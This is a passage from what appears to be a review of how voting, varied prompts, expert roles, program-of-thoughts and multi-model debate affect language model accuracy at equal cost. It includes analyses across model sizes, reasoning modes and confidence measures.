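Adding the DiPT instructions to a step-by-step prompt raised accuracy by 3 to 6 points on four datasets. Both versions used one call, but the DiPT responses work through several solutions, so the gain could come from extra computation. In a fairer test, which took a majority vote over five calls for each version, DiPT raised accuracy from 85% to 88% on DROP, a reading test, and from 60% to 62% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The two versions still used different numbers of tokens, and with 300 questions per dataset the standard error is 2 to 3 points, so chance could explain these gains. A single DiPT response scored 87% on DROP and 60% on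 GPQA, at least as good as five votes with the ordinary prompt, which is the most favourable result for DiPT.

*Multi-expert Prompting Improves Reliability, Safety and Usefulness of Large Language Models* (Do, Duong and colleagues, 2024) uses a separate call for each viewpoint. The model names three experts suited to the question and answers once as each of them. A merging prompt then has it list the points that most experts share, resolve conflicts, add points that only one expert made, and write a combined answer. Finally, the model picks the best of the combined answer and the three originals. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, a judging model rated 89.4% of GPT-3.5's answers as true with this method, compared with 80.7% when GPT-3.5 answered as a single expert and 68.1% with a plain prompt.

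The method used an average of 2,346 tokens per TruthfulQA question, about 23 times as many as one step-by-step answer. Do and colleagues also applied their merging procedure to three plain answers, which comes closer to comparing the methods at equal token use. This scored 78.4% with GPT-3.5, but they sampled at temperature zero, so the three answers must have been nearly identical and left little to merge. When they spread the temperatures from 0 to 0.8, the score was 72.2%. With Mistral-7B, a smaller model, the plain answers at spread temperatures scored 81.7% and the experts 87.2%. The roles therefore seem to have contributed something that plain resampling did not.

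In one example, two of the three experts repeated a superstition about bad luck, while the third, an animal behaviourist, wrote that it had no real effect. The merged answer included the correction, whereas a vote would have chosen the superstition. Merging works for free text because one answer can contain several points. On multiple-choice questions, self-consistency beat the experts in 19 of 20 comparisons, even though its answers varied little at the low temperature used.

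### Votes over different prompts

A vote over different prompts is easier to compare with plain resampling because each answer counts once in both. In *Dipper*, Hu, Lau and colleagues (2025) started with seven general reasoning prompts, such as "Answer this question as a scientist would." They took a vote over seven answers per question from a small mathematics model, Qwen2-MATH-1.5B, on MATH, a set of competition problems.

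- Seven votes with no reasoning prompt scored 55.76%.
- Seven votes with one of the prompts scored 56.55%, averaged over the seven prompts.
- One vote from each prompt scored 57.31%.

About half of the total gain of 1.55 points (0.79 points) comes from the reasoning prompts being better than no prompt, and the other half (0.76 points) comes from mixing them. The test set had 480 questions, so the gain from mixing amounts to about four questions.

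The full Dipper method chooses its prompts from a larger pool. GPT-4o first writes 200 reasoning prompts. The small model tries each one on 20 questions with known answers, which gives every prompt *w* an estimated accuracy u(w). Another program converts each prompt into a vector that represents its meaning. Dipper then builds a set of prompts one at a time, always adding the prompt that most increases

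log det(R Rᵀ) + α Σ u(w),

where the rows of *R* are the vectors of the chosen prompts and α sets the weight given to accuracy. The determinant is the squared volume of the shape that the vectors span. Two prompts with nearly the same meaning point in nearly the same direction and span very little volume, so the first term favours prompts that differ.

In one illustration, five varied prompts had a log-determinant of −1.24, while five rewordings of "let's think step by step" had −1.80. At α = 1, the rewordings would have to be about 11 points more accurate on average to make up the difference.

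On MATH, the prompts chosen this way beat plain resampling with the same number of votes at every size that Hu and colleagues highlight. They plot the margin but give no figure for it, describing it as about as large as the gain from replacing the 1.5-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter one. The margin was smaller on GSM8K, where the small model already did well.

Counting only the votes leaves out the calls used to choose the prompts. Trying 200 prompts on 20 questions takes 4,000 calls, or about eight for each of the 480 test questions. A user with many more questions would need fewer of these extra calls per question, but choosing the prompts also used 20 known answers that plain resampling did not have. These answers may not have helped much, because an accuracy measured on 20 questions has a standard error of about 11 points, and most of the 200 prompts had true accuracies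 between about 46% and 56%. Picking the prompts with the highest estimated accuracy did worse than the full method, but with estimates this noisy, that was close to picking at random.

Nitarach tested the same idea on harder problems and found no gain. The AIMO 3 competition has 50 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and each entry had five hours on one graphics processor. The model, gpt-oss-120b, could write and run Python code. It had up to eight attempts at each problem and stopped early if four of them reached the same answer. The original prompt was an instruction to work step by step, with planning and checking. The three alternatives were instructions to try small cases first, to work backwards from the constraints, or to classify the problem and apply a standard technique.

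| Prompts for the eight attempts | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Original only | 39.3 (average of 21 runs) |
| 5 original, 1 of each alternative | 40 |
| 3 original, 2 small cases, 2 backwards, 1 classify | 40 |
| 2 of each | 38 |
| Small cases only | 37 |
| Backwards only | 39 |
| Classify only | 36 |

Two of the three mixes scored slightly above the baseline, so the table doesn't support Nitarach's conclusion that more diversity steadily lowers the score. The baseline runs ranged from 34 to 42, with a standard deviation of 1.7, and all three mixes are within one standard deviation of the baseline average. The mixes average 39.3, the same as the baseline. Because each mix was run only once, that average has a standard error of about 1 problem, so a real gain or loss of one or two problems could easily go unnoticed.

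A single run can be misleading. In the same study, the model solved 41 problems when another prompt told it to write code first, which looked like an improvement, but it solved 38 and 34 in two repeat runs.

The scores suggest that weaker prompts cancelled any benefit of variety. Votes using only one of the four prompts solved 37.8 problems on average, and the equal mix solved 38. Hu and colleagues found a gain of 0.76 points from mixing in the same comparison, but most of the figures here come from single runs.

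### The error in the correlation estimate

Nitarach blames the lack of gain on votes that were already uncorrelated, but the estimate of the correlation ρ behind this claim depends only on the number of votes. The algebra shows why. If *v* of the *N* votes on a problem are right and p̂ = v/N, the estimate is

ρ̂ = [v(v − 1)/(N(N − 1)) − p̂²] / [p̂(1 − p̂)].

The first term is the share of pairs in which both votes are right. Subtracting p̂² is meant to remove the share expected from independent votes. But after substituting v/N for p̂, the numerator is

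v(v − 1)/(N(N − 1)) − v²/N² = −v(N − v)/(N²(N − 1)),

and the denominator is v(N − v)/N². Everything that depends on *v* cancels, which leaves

ρ̂ = −1/(N − 1).

When a right vote is drawn from a small set and not put back, a smaller share of the remaining votes is right. Pairs of votes therefore look negatively correlated, regardless of how the model produced them.

All the reported values fit this formula. The value is −0.5 for the eleven problems with three votes, −0.25 for the one with five, and −0.067 for those with 16. For three votes, −0.5 is the only possible value, although Nitarach describes it as the lowest possible one.

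Nitarach also inferred from the negative values that wrong answers scatter widely instead of clustering. The formula can't show that either, because it uses only the number of right votes. Wrong answers may well scatter on olympiad problems, and mixing prompts would then add little. Checking whether they scatter would require counting the distinct wrong answers.

### Reasoning in words and in programs

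The clearest gain for the same number of samples comes from two framings that differ much more than two reasoning prompts do. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (Saparkhan, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) alternated between reasoning in words and program-of-thoughts, in which the model writes code to get the answer. Solutions in words tend to contain arithmetic slips such as "53 − 35 = 8". Programs calculate correctly but may encode the wrong relationship, for example by dividing where they should take a remainder.

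They tested five models on 500 questions from each of five datasets, mainly involving mathematics, tables and finance. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Method | Words only | Programs only | Half words, half programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 81.4% | 78.5% | – |
| Vote over 40 answers | 84.6% | 82.9% | 85.6% |

Voting over 40 solutions written in words instead of taking one added 3.2 points, and replacing half of them with programs added another 1.0, so voting alone accounts for about three quarters of the total gain. Programs were the weaker mode overall, but the mix beat both single modes for every model and on every dataset. Compared with the better mode for each dataset, the gain ranged from 0.2 points on questions about tables to 1.8 on MATH. A better single framing therefore can't explain the result. It fits the theoretical case in which framings lead to different wrong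 answers but the same right one.

The framings also differ in more than wording, because the computer does a program's arithmetic exactly. Two prompts that both ask for reasoning in words may produce more similar errors.

Saparkhan and colleagues' larger claim is that their method needs fewer samples. They stop sampling as soon as any word solution and any program agree on an answer. This took an average of 4.3 samples per question instead of 40, a 9.3-fold reduction, with an accuracy of 85.4%. For 78.6% of questions, the first two answers already agreed.

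The factor of 9.3 comes from comparing a method that stops early with one that never does. An older rule, which stops once one answer has a safe lead, needed 7.2 word solutions and scored 84.6%. The new method uses about 40% fewer samples than that rule. Mixing the framings did not save samples by itself, since the older rule needed 8.2 samples when applied to the mix. The saving comes from treating agreement between the two framings as stronger evidence than agreement within one. When Saparkhan and colleagues instead stopped whenever the first two word solutions agreed, or the first two programs, accuracy fell below that of the corresponding full vote.

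Agreement between framings doesn't guarantee a right answer. Saparkhan and colleagues call an answer safe if it is right or if the full vote would also have been wrong. After one agreement, the answer was safe at least 99% of the time for every model. Stopping early therefore rarely loses a right answer that the full vote would have given, but any answer counts as safe on questions the full vote gets wrong. In some of these questions, both framings misread the problem in the same way, for example by treating a recurring pay rise as a single one or the year a company breaks even as its first profitable year. Saparkhan and colleagues conclude that voting mostly removes slips in calculation and execution and does little to correct misunderstandings.

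The stopping rule is also less reliable when the model is weak. Llama-3.2-3B got 35.6% on MATH with a single solution written in words and only 19.2% with a single program. The mixed vote still beat the vote using only solutions in words, by 48.4% to 46.6%. After extra training in both modes, the two full votes scored 52.8% and 51.4%, but stopping at the first agreement scored only 49.8%.

### One right answer among a hundred

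Wang, Chen and colleagues also tested their theorem's prediction that varied framings help best-of-N. GPT-4o-mini wrote 100 answers to each question, either from the plain prompt or with a different idea for solving the problem added each time. The ideas came from GPT-4o-mini, from the older GPT-3.5, or from a pool of four models that also included a Llama and a Qwen model. The table shows how often at least one of the 100 answers was right.

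| Test | Plain prompt | Own ideas | Ideas from GPT-3.5 | Ideas from four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 78.5% | 83.5% | 80.0% | 87.0% |
| MATH | 73.0% | 76.0% | 74.0% | 79.0% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 90.9% | 93.3% | 92.1% | 95.1% |

The largest gains, 8.5 points on MMLU-Pro and 6 on MATH, depend on ideas from other models. With its own ideas, GPT-4o-mini gained 5 points on MMLU-Pro and 3 on MATH. The extra gain could come from knowledge that GPT-4o-mini lacks, or from the greater variety of ideas from four sources. GPT-3.5's ideas alone helped less than GPT-4o-mini's own, so using another model isn't enough by itself. The limit of 100 answers doesn't count the calls that generated the ideas.

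The MMLU-Pro result is weak evidence of better reasoning because most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so 100 random guesses would include the right one 99.997% of the time. The plain prompt scored far below this because the model kept giving the same few options. If a framing raises the right option's probability from 0.5% to 1%, the chance of seeing it at least once in 100 answers rises from 39% to 63%, but it would still almost never win a vote among those answers.

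Guessing is much harder on MATH, where answers are open-ended, and on programming tasks, where the code must pass tests. A control experiment on MBPP, another set of programming tasks, also shows that not every addition to the prompt helps. At least one of 100 programs passed on 82.1% of tasks with the plain prompt, 81.6% with lines from the nonsense poem "Jabberwocky" added, 82.6% with different roles and 89.9% with different solution strategies. The poem left the programs about as similar as before, while the strategies made them more varied.

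On HumanEval, Wang, Chen and colleagues also compared using a single idea for all 100 attempts with using 50 or 100 different ideas. The single idea did noticeably worse, as one would expect if the variety of the ideas matters as well as their content.

When they took a majority vote on MATH instead of counting a question as solved if any answer was right, the framings did not consistently improve on plain resampling. This agrees with their Proposition 5.1, which requires the right answer to be the most common one. The framings still helped when GPT-4o-mini scored its own MATH solutions, but this test counted a question as solved if any of the ten best-scored solutions was right, so the scoring shortened the list without choosing a single answer.

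### Debate between copies of a model

In a debate, copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own, usually for a few rounds, before a final vote. The first-round answers are ordinary samples, so comparing a vote on them with the final vote shows what the discussion adds. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) made this comparison on seven tasks, using five copies of each of two small models. The table shows average accuracy, with the best of the nine debate formats for each model.

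| Model and tasks | One answer | Vote before debate | Vote after best debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, all seven tasks | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all seven tasks | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, without arithmetic | – | 73.2% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, without arithmetic | – | 69.7% | 67.4% |

For both models, a vote on the five initial answers scored higher on average than two rounds of debate, which required 15 answers in total. For Qwen, the whole advantage comes from a set of arithmetic problems on which the vote scored 99% and this debate format 76%. The two were practically equal on the other six tasks. These results give no reason to add the debate rounds, though they don't show that debate usually does harm.

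Choi and colleagues explain this with a model of how the copies update their answers. Each copy starts with a certain weight for each answer and adds one unit of weight for every copy that gives that answer. Suppose a copy has a weight of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so it is right 60% of the time. It then reads five answers from copies like itself. On average three are right and two are wrong, so the new weights are 6 and 4, which still gives 60%. In a particular debate the copy may see four right answers or only two, and its chance of being right rises or falls, but the expected change is zero, which makes the process a martingale.

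This theorem assumes that copies count answers without judging the arguments for them, which excludes the main reason to expect debate to help. If a sound argument persuaded more copies than a faulty one, the expected belief in the right answer would rise. The experiments somewhat support the assumption, since the copies' average accuracy stayed almost flat from round to round. Even when this average doesn't change, discussion can make the final vote worse, because copies that have read the same answers are more likely to make the same mistakes.

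Choi and colleagues then changed the rules so that a copy kept its answer if that answer matched the majority. With Qwen, the average after two rounds rose to 76.3%, about the same as the vote before any debate. Keeping every right answer fixed raised the average above 80%, but this requires knowing which answers are right.

Choi and colleagues also tested framings directly by giving the five copies of Qwen different roles, such as mathematician, lawyer and programmer, and taking a vote without any debate. On GSM8K, the vote scored 93.7% with the roles and 94.0% when all copies had the same prompt. Single answers were less accurate with the roles (80.5%) than without them (87.1%), so variety may have made up for weaker prompts in the vote. On medical questions, the vote scored 82.4% with the roles and 79.4% without them, a difference of eight right answers out of 272 that could be chance.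 Debate among the medical roles scored 84.2%, slightly more than their vote.

Later results suggest that the choice of models matters. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared a majority vote with methods in which a model repeatedly revises its answer or uses one round of answers as input to the next. For two models trained to reason at length, nearly all of these methods did worse than the vote on mathematics and science questions. Llama-3.3-70B, which lacks that training, sometimes did better with them than with the vote. Wang, Zhu and colleagues ran the methods that needed the most computation only once, so small differences mean little. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues found that discussion helped groups of different models but not groups of copies of one model. This points to another limit on Choi and colleagues' result, because different models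 can bring knowledge to a debate that copies of one model don't have.

### The results side by side

The table gives the comparison in each study that comes closest to equal cost, and the source of gain it supports.

| Study | What was equal | Result | Source of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just and colleagues | Five calls, but not tokens | 85% to 88% on DROP, 60% to 62% on GPQA | Content or extra computation |
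| Do and colleagues | Three answers and the same merging procedure | 81.7% to 87.2% on TruthfulQA with Mistral | Content of the roles, for free text |
| Hu and colleagues | Seven votes | 55.8% to 57.3% on MATH | Half content, half diversity |
| Nitarach | Up to eight attempts | 39.3 problems with one prompt; 40, 40 and 38 with mixes | No gain to explain |
| Saparkhan and colleagues | 40 votes | 84.6% to 85.6% over five datasets | Diversity, on top of a larger gain from averaging |
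| Wang, Chen and colleagues | 100 answers, not counting calls for ideas | 73% to 79% on MATH if any right answer counts; no consistent gain from voting | Diversity and borrowed content, if a checker can find the right answer |
| Choi and colleagues | Five votes, with and without roles | 94.0% to 93.7% on GSM8K, 79.4% to 82.4% on medicine | Mostly averaging |
| Wang, Zhu and colleagues | Similar amounts of computation | Voting beat nearly all revision methods for two reasoning models | Averaging |

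## Model size, capability and reasoning mode

Most of these comparisons used one or two models, many of them small or several years old. If a method mainly corrects careless mistakes, it should help less as models make fewer of them. Researchers have looked for such a decline by comparing models of different sizes and generations, and by testing one model with its reasoning mode on and off. (In reasoning mode, a model writes a long chain of thought before it answers.)

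### The fallacy method on Llama models

Jeong and colleagues also tested their method on Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B, open models from Meta whose names give their size in billions of parameters. The table shows macro-F1 with a single explanation question, then with all three ranked questions. It leaves out COVID-19, which has too few texts.

| Model | LOGIC | ARGOTARIO | CLIMATE | PROPAGANDA |
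|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.32, 0.19 | 0.29, 0.20 | 0.32, 0.16 | 0.08, 0.06 |
| Llama2-13B | 0.32, 0.21 | 0.34, 0.20 | 0.26, 0.19 | 0.10, 0.08 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.50, 0.36 | 0.42, 0.29 | 0.37, 0.40 | 0.09, 0.09 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.32, 0.32 | 0.67, 0.69 | 0.65, 0.58 | 0.15, 0.17 |

Jeong and colleagues report that the ranked combination improves scores most for the GPT models, although for GPT-3.5 the explanation question alone comes close. For the Llama models, the explanation question alone usually did better. With COVID-19 included, it scored higher in 12 of 15 comparisons, tied in one and scored lower in two. The questions clearly helped, since Llama3-8B scored only 0.13 on LOGIC with a zero-shot prompt, but adding two more questions and a ranking reduced the gain.

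Jeong and colleagues suggest that the Llama models are too small to use a complex combination of questions. If so, the gap between the two versions should be smallest for the 13-billion-parameter model. Averaged over all five datasets, the gap was 0.10 for Llama2-7B, 0.08 for Llama2-13B and 0.05 for Llama3-8B. Llama3-8B, which had the smallest gap, has fewer parameters than Llama2-13B but is newer and better trained. It also scored 0.50 on LOGIC, while GPT-4 scored 0.37 with the full method, so size is a poor guide to how well a model uses the questions.

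The evidence better supports the idea that the older models handled the long final prompt poorly. Llama2-7B averaged 0.25 on LOGIC when the three questions were used one at a time but scored 0.19 with all three together, so picking one question at random would have worked better. The same happened in nine of the ten comparisons for the Llama2 models, but in only two of five for Llama3-8B. Poor instruction-following could explain this as well as size could. The Llama2 versions appear to be base models, which have had no training in following instructions, and Jeong and colleagues note that the Llama models did not always follow the instruction to return only a label. The researchers therefore had to find the label inside a longer output and calculate its confidence from those tokens, so the Llama and GPT rankings are based on slightly different scores.

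A version of GPT-3.5 wrote the questions for every model, including GPT-4. The Llama results, like the RoBERTa results, therefore show only that a small model can use another model's analysis. GPT-4 might have gained more or less from its own questions than from those of a weaker model. Jeong and colleagues report the unranked version only for the GPT models, so it is unclear whether the ranking or the extra questions lowered the Llama scores.

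### Paraphrases across five sizes of one model

Comparing sizes within one family avoids some of these problems. *Rephrasing to Remember* (Guo, Zhao and Yoshinaga, March 2026) tested five Qwen3 models, each of which wrote its own paraphrases. The model rewrites a question up to twice, then processes the original and the paraphrases in parallel. At each step, the method averages the next-token probabilities across these versions, picks the most probable token and appends it to every version. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with using the original question alone. HotpotQA questions require combining several facts, while MyriadLAMA questions need only one. Each column covers 200 questions, with or without five worked examples in the prompt.

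| Model | HotpotQA, no examples | HotpotQA, five examples | MyriadLAMA, no examples | MyriadLAMA, five examples | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +6.5 | +2.5 | −1.0 | −14.5 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +3.5 | +11.0 | +5.0 | −5.5 | +3.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | +9.0 | +12.0 | +10.5 | +1.5 | +8.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.0 | +11.5 | +5.0 | −0.5 | +7.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | +14.0 | +6.0 | +4.5 | +9.5 | +8.5 |

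The average gain rises with model size up to 4 billion parameters and then levels off, which only partly supports Guo and colleagues' conclusion that the method works better on larger models. Even the largest model got fewer than half of the questions right, so the study doesn't show what happens when a model rarely makes mistakes.

The most likely explanation for the gains is that each wording causes some errors of its own, which averaging reduces. Better wording doesn't explain them, because single paraphrases usually did slightly worse than the original questions. With five examples, Qwen3-14B got 33.5% on HotpotQA with the original questions, 30.0% on average with single paraphrases and 39.5% with the combination. Sampling noise doesn't explain the gains either, because the method always picks the most probable token, and averaging identical prompts would change nothing. But Guo and colleagues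 did not compare the method with a vote over plain samples, which might have recovered some of the same answers.

The two smallest models lost accuracy on MyriadLAMA partly because they wrote bad paraphrases, including meaningless tokens and copies of the worked examples. In another test, Guo and colleagues used sets of five ready-made paraphrases and counted how many produced the right answer on their own. When three of the five did, the combined answer was right 80% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. When two did, it was right 54% to 67% of the time, and when none did, 4% or 5%. This measure of quality is partly circular, because a paraphrase counts as good only if the model already answers it correctly. Still, the results suggest that small models have more trouble writing and answering the paraphrases than combining them. The Llama models, by contrast, received usable questions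 but did badly when given several at once.

### When voting hurts small models

Two 2026 studies have titles about self-consistency hurting small models. Their results depend on whether one counts the questions that voting makes worse or measures total accuracy.

In Bahuguna's study, voting lowered accuracy on most questions, but large gains on a few raised the average. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell by 47 percentage points on the worst-affected question and rose by 66 on the most improved.

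*When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested still smaller models, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B, each at normal precision and in a compressed 4-bit version. It compared one greedy answer with a vote over five samples on 200 GSM8K problems and 200 MATH problems. Across the eight combinations of model version and dataset, the vote turned a right answer into a wrong one on 3% to 10.5% of problems, and a wrong answer into a right one on 4% to 12.5%. Total accuracy rose by 1.5 to 7 points in seven of the eight combinations.

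The exception was the compressed Qwen model on MATH, where accuracy fell from 12.5% to 9.5%. Voting corrected 8 wrong answers and replaced 14 right ones with wrong ones. If voting had no effect on accuracy, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 29% of the time. Yang and colleagues also show that a perfect rule for choosing between the greedy answer and the vote would have beaten voting every time. This is true by definition whenever voting replaces any right answer with a wrong one, and such a rule would need to know the correct answers.

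These small models' answers varied widely between attempts. The uncompressed Qwen model produced 3.8 different answers per problem in five attempts, and in 80% to 90% of the cases where voting did harm, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes. Much of the harm therefore comes from votes decided by very thin margins. The comparison also somewhat favours the greedy answer, because the five votes were sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which makes a weak model's individual answers less reliable.

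### Why gains look small near the ceiling

Critics usually say that voting barely helps strong models. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) tested two Gemini 2.5 models, using a second model to pick the most consistent answer from each set of responses. Sampling 20 responses instead of one raised Flash-Lite's accuracy on HotpotQA by 0.4 percentage points, or one question out of 250. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on MATH rose from 98% to 99.6% with 15 responses, which used about 15 times as many tokens.

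A gain in percentage points is misleading when accuracy is already so high. Suppose voting removes a quarter of a model's errors. A model that starts at 60% rises to 70%, a gain of 10 points. A model that starts at 96% rises to 97%, a gain of 1 point, although voting has worked equally well. Dividing the gain by the room left for improvement corrects for this:

share of errors removed = (accuracy after voting − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before).

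For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this gives 1.6/2.0, or 80%. In the original self-consistency result, PaLM-540B's accuracy rose from 56.5% to 74.4%, which gives 17.9/43.5, or 41%. By this measure, voting was no less effective for Gemini than for PaLM. The 80% is very uncertain, though, because it probably reflects a drop from about five errors to one.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compares the first answer with a vote over five answers on 1,037 questions from past versions of the American law school admission test.

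| Model | One answer | Vote over five | Net reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.3% | 99.0% | 18 of 28 (64%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.6% | 98.6% | 11 of 25 (44%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.1% | 98.0% | 9 of 30 (30%) |

The paper calls these gains negligible and describes the models' errors as deterministic, meaning they recur in every sample. GPT-5's and Gemini's errors did recur in every sample on a separate test of 77 questions, but each model made only two errors there. On the larger set, voting corrected most of GPT-5's errors without making any right answer wrong. The results therefore don't show that voting stops working on strong models, though the gain may not be worth five times the cost.

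Loo also reports that Flash-Lite's accuracy on MATH fell slightly with more than 15 responses, and suggests that extra responses add noise on problems the model already solves. The theory of voting predicts the opposite, since more votes make the most common answer more reliable. The small drop could more easily be due to chance or to mistakes by the model that picked the answer.

The correction also matters when comparing the benefit of different framings across models. In the experiment by Saparkhan and colleagues, replacing half of the word solutions with programs raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on MATH from 52.6% to 56.4%, and GPT-4o's from 75.8% to 77.8%. The gain in points was nearly half as large for GPT-4o, but for both models the mix removed about 8% of the errors left after a vote over words alone. On GSM8K, the mix raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 2 points and lowered GPT-4o's by 0.2 points,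 which is one question. These differences are small for datasets of 500 questions each, but they are not evidence that the benefit of mixing disappears as soon as models improve.

### The same weights with reasoning on and off

Reasoning models might also gain less from voting because their remaining errors are more alike. Comparing two different models can't show whether this is true. In *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026), for example, the reasoning model Phi-4-Reasoning+ gained less from voting than GPT-OSS 20B, but the two also differ in size, design and training.

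Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which can answer with or without a long chain of thought using the same weights. Each answered 1,171 questions from five benchmarks eight times in each mode. To measure how alike the errors were, Althoubi used a collision index, the chance that two wrong answers drawn at random from the same question's samples are identical. If *n* of the samples are wrong and *n_a* of those give the particular answer *a*, the index is

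C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)], summed over the different wrong answers.

Suppose a model labels the Annie sentence eight times and is right twice. If four of the wrong labels are ad populum and two are false causality, the index is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1)/(6 × 5), or 0.47, and ad populum wins the vote. If the six wrong labels are all different, the index is 0, and the correct label, faulty generalization, wins with two votes. The same accuracy can lead to a right or wrong result, depending on how the errors are spread across labels.

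The table gives the average index with reasoning off and then on. AIME and AMC are mathematics competitions, and GPQA and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice tests.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.38 to 0.51 | 0.30 to 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 to 0.26 | 0.10 to 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 to 0.25 | 0.16 to 0.59 |
| GPQA | 0.65 to 0.77 | 0.61 to 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 to 0.75 | 0.59 to 0.77 |

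Reasoning raised the index in all ten comparisons. Part of this could be a selection effect, because a question counts only if the model gets it wrong at least twice, and reasoning leaves fewer such questions. On MATH, Qwen3-8B had 117 of them with reasoning off and 25 with it on, and the 25 were presumably harder. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis on questions that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes. The index was higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough questions. Most of these differences could be chance on their own, so the evidence is mainly their consistent direction. All nine also come from two models in one family.

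One would expect voting to remove a smaller share of errors when the errors are more alike. On MATH, the share barely changed.

| Model | Reasoning | One answer | Vote over eight | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 84.4% | 89.4% | 5.0 | 0.321 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 94.8% | 96.4% | 1.6 | 0.308 |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 85.4% | 89.8% | 4.4 | 0.301 |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 95.8% | 97.0% | 1.2 | 0.286 |

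Voting seems to help more than three times as much with reasoning off when the gain is measured in points, but the difference almost vanishes when it is measured as the share of errors removed. Althoubi also tested two Olmo models that reason and two Gemma models that don't. Across all eight model settings, voting removed an average share of 0.250 of the errors on MATH with reasoning and 0.249 without. On the other four benchmarks combined, it removed a larger share with reasoning (0.163) than without (0.091), though these averages mix different model families.

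Althoubi's explanation is that reasoning also reduces the number of questions where the spread of errors matters. If most of a model's samples are right, the vote is right however the errors are spread, and in this data voting gave a wrong answer to such questions at most 0.2% of the time. Reasoning reduced the share of questions with fewer than half of the samples right from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. For Qwen3-8B on MATH, this share fell by a factor of 3.4, slightly more than the error rate, which fell by a factor of 3.0. Occasional errors that a vote can correct therefore made up a slightly larger share of the remaining errors, which offset the greater similarity of the others.

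On questions where the right answer was in the minority, voting seemed to work less well with reasoning on. For Qwen3-8B, the right answer still won 6.7% of the time with reasoning on and 13.0% with it off. For Qwen3-32B, it won 14.9% of the time with reasoning on and 20.1% with it off. There were too few such questions to rule out chance.

In Althoubi's data on MATH, one answer with reasoning was more accurate than a vote over eight answers without it, and used fewer tokens. Qwen3-8B's single reasoned answer took about 5,250 tokens and was right 94.8% of the time, while the vote took about 9,600 tokens and was right 89.4% of the time. Qwen3-32B showed the same pattern.

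*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) supports the view that reasoning does more than vary the answers. For models trained to reason, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, reasoning raised the share of factual questions that the model got right in most of its responses. More variety alone could produce an occasional right answer, but it would not make the model right more consistently. Consistency got worse for Gemma 3 models, which were only prompted to think step by step. *ReasonLab* (2026) compared two strong models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and found that turning reasoning on helped one six times as much as the other, so the exact figures for Qwen3 may not apply to other models.

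### Framings on models released in 2026

There appears to be no published test of the counterargument, explanation and goal questions on a model released in 2026. The closest evidence comes from checking mathematical proofs. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* tested a combination of eight distinct prompts on Qwen3.5-35B, among other open models. One general prompt runs five times, so the combination takes 12 calls. On one set of proofs, the average of the model's accuracy on valid and on flawed proofs rose from 75.5% with one call to 85.2% with all 12. The varied prompts also did better in the paper's equal-cost comparison.

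That success depended on labelled examples. The researchers had an AI coding agent revise the prompts repeatedly, testing each version with GPT-OSS-120B on proofs that human experts had graded. The resulting prompts also worked on Qwen3.5-35B, so they were not specific to one model. But the researchers did not try the combination on the two frontier models in the study, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those models were still sensitive to framing. A strict prompt that required step-by-step checking lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 27.3%, mostly because the model rejected valid proofs.

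*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) asked GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to solve mathematics problems by several strategies within one response. It measured how varied the strategies were but didn't compare them with the same amount of plain sampling.

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, put finance questions to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 in their original wording and in three paraphrases. They did not test voting, but their results show one of its limits. Among the errors that the models repeated most consistently, 68.5% were the same wrong answer in every paraphrase, so no vote over those paraphrases could correct them. To do that, a framing would have to change how the model approaches the question, as switching from words to programs does. Nobody seems to have published an equal-cost test of such framings on these models.

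## Whether confidence becomes more accurate

A method that doesn't raise accuracy could still be useful if it showed which answers to trust. Someone using a model to label a thousand arguments could check only the low-confidence labels by hand. This saves work only if the wrong labels tend to have low confidence.

### Three measures of confidence

Token probability, stated confidence and agreement (the share of repeated answers that match) can differ widely for the same answer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence with token probability in 30 open models on eight classification tasks. The two had an average correlation of 0.135 from question to question. A result for one measure may therefore not hold for another.

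Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, while AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model labels ten texts. It gives five labels 90% confidence and gets four right, and gives the other five 70% confidence and gets two right. The gaps are 10 and 30 percentage points, which average to an ECE of 20 points, or 0.20.

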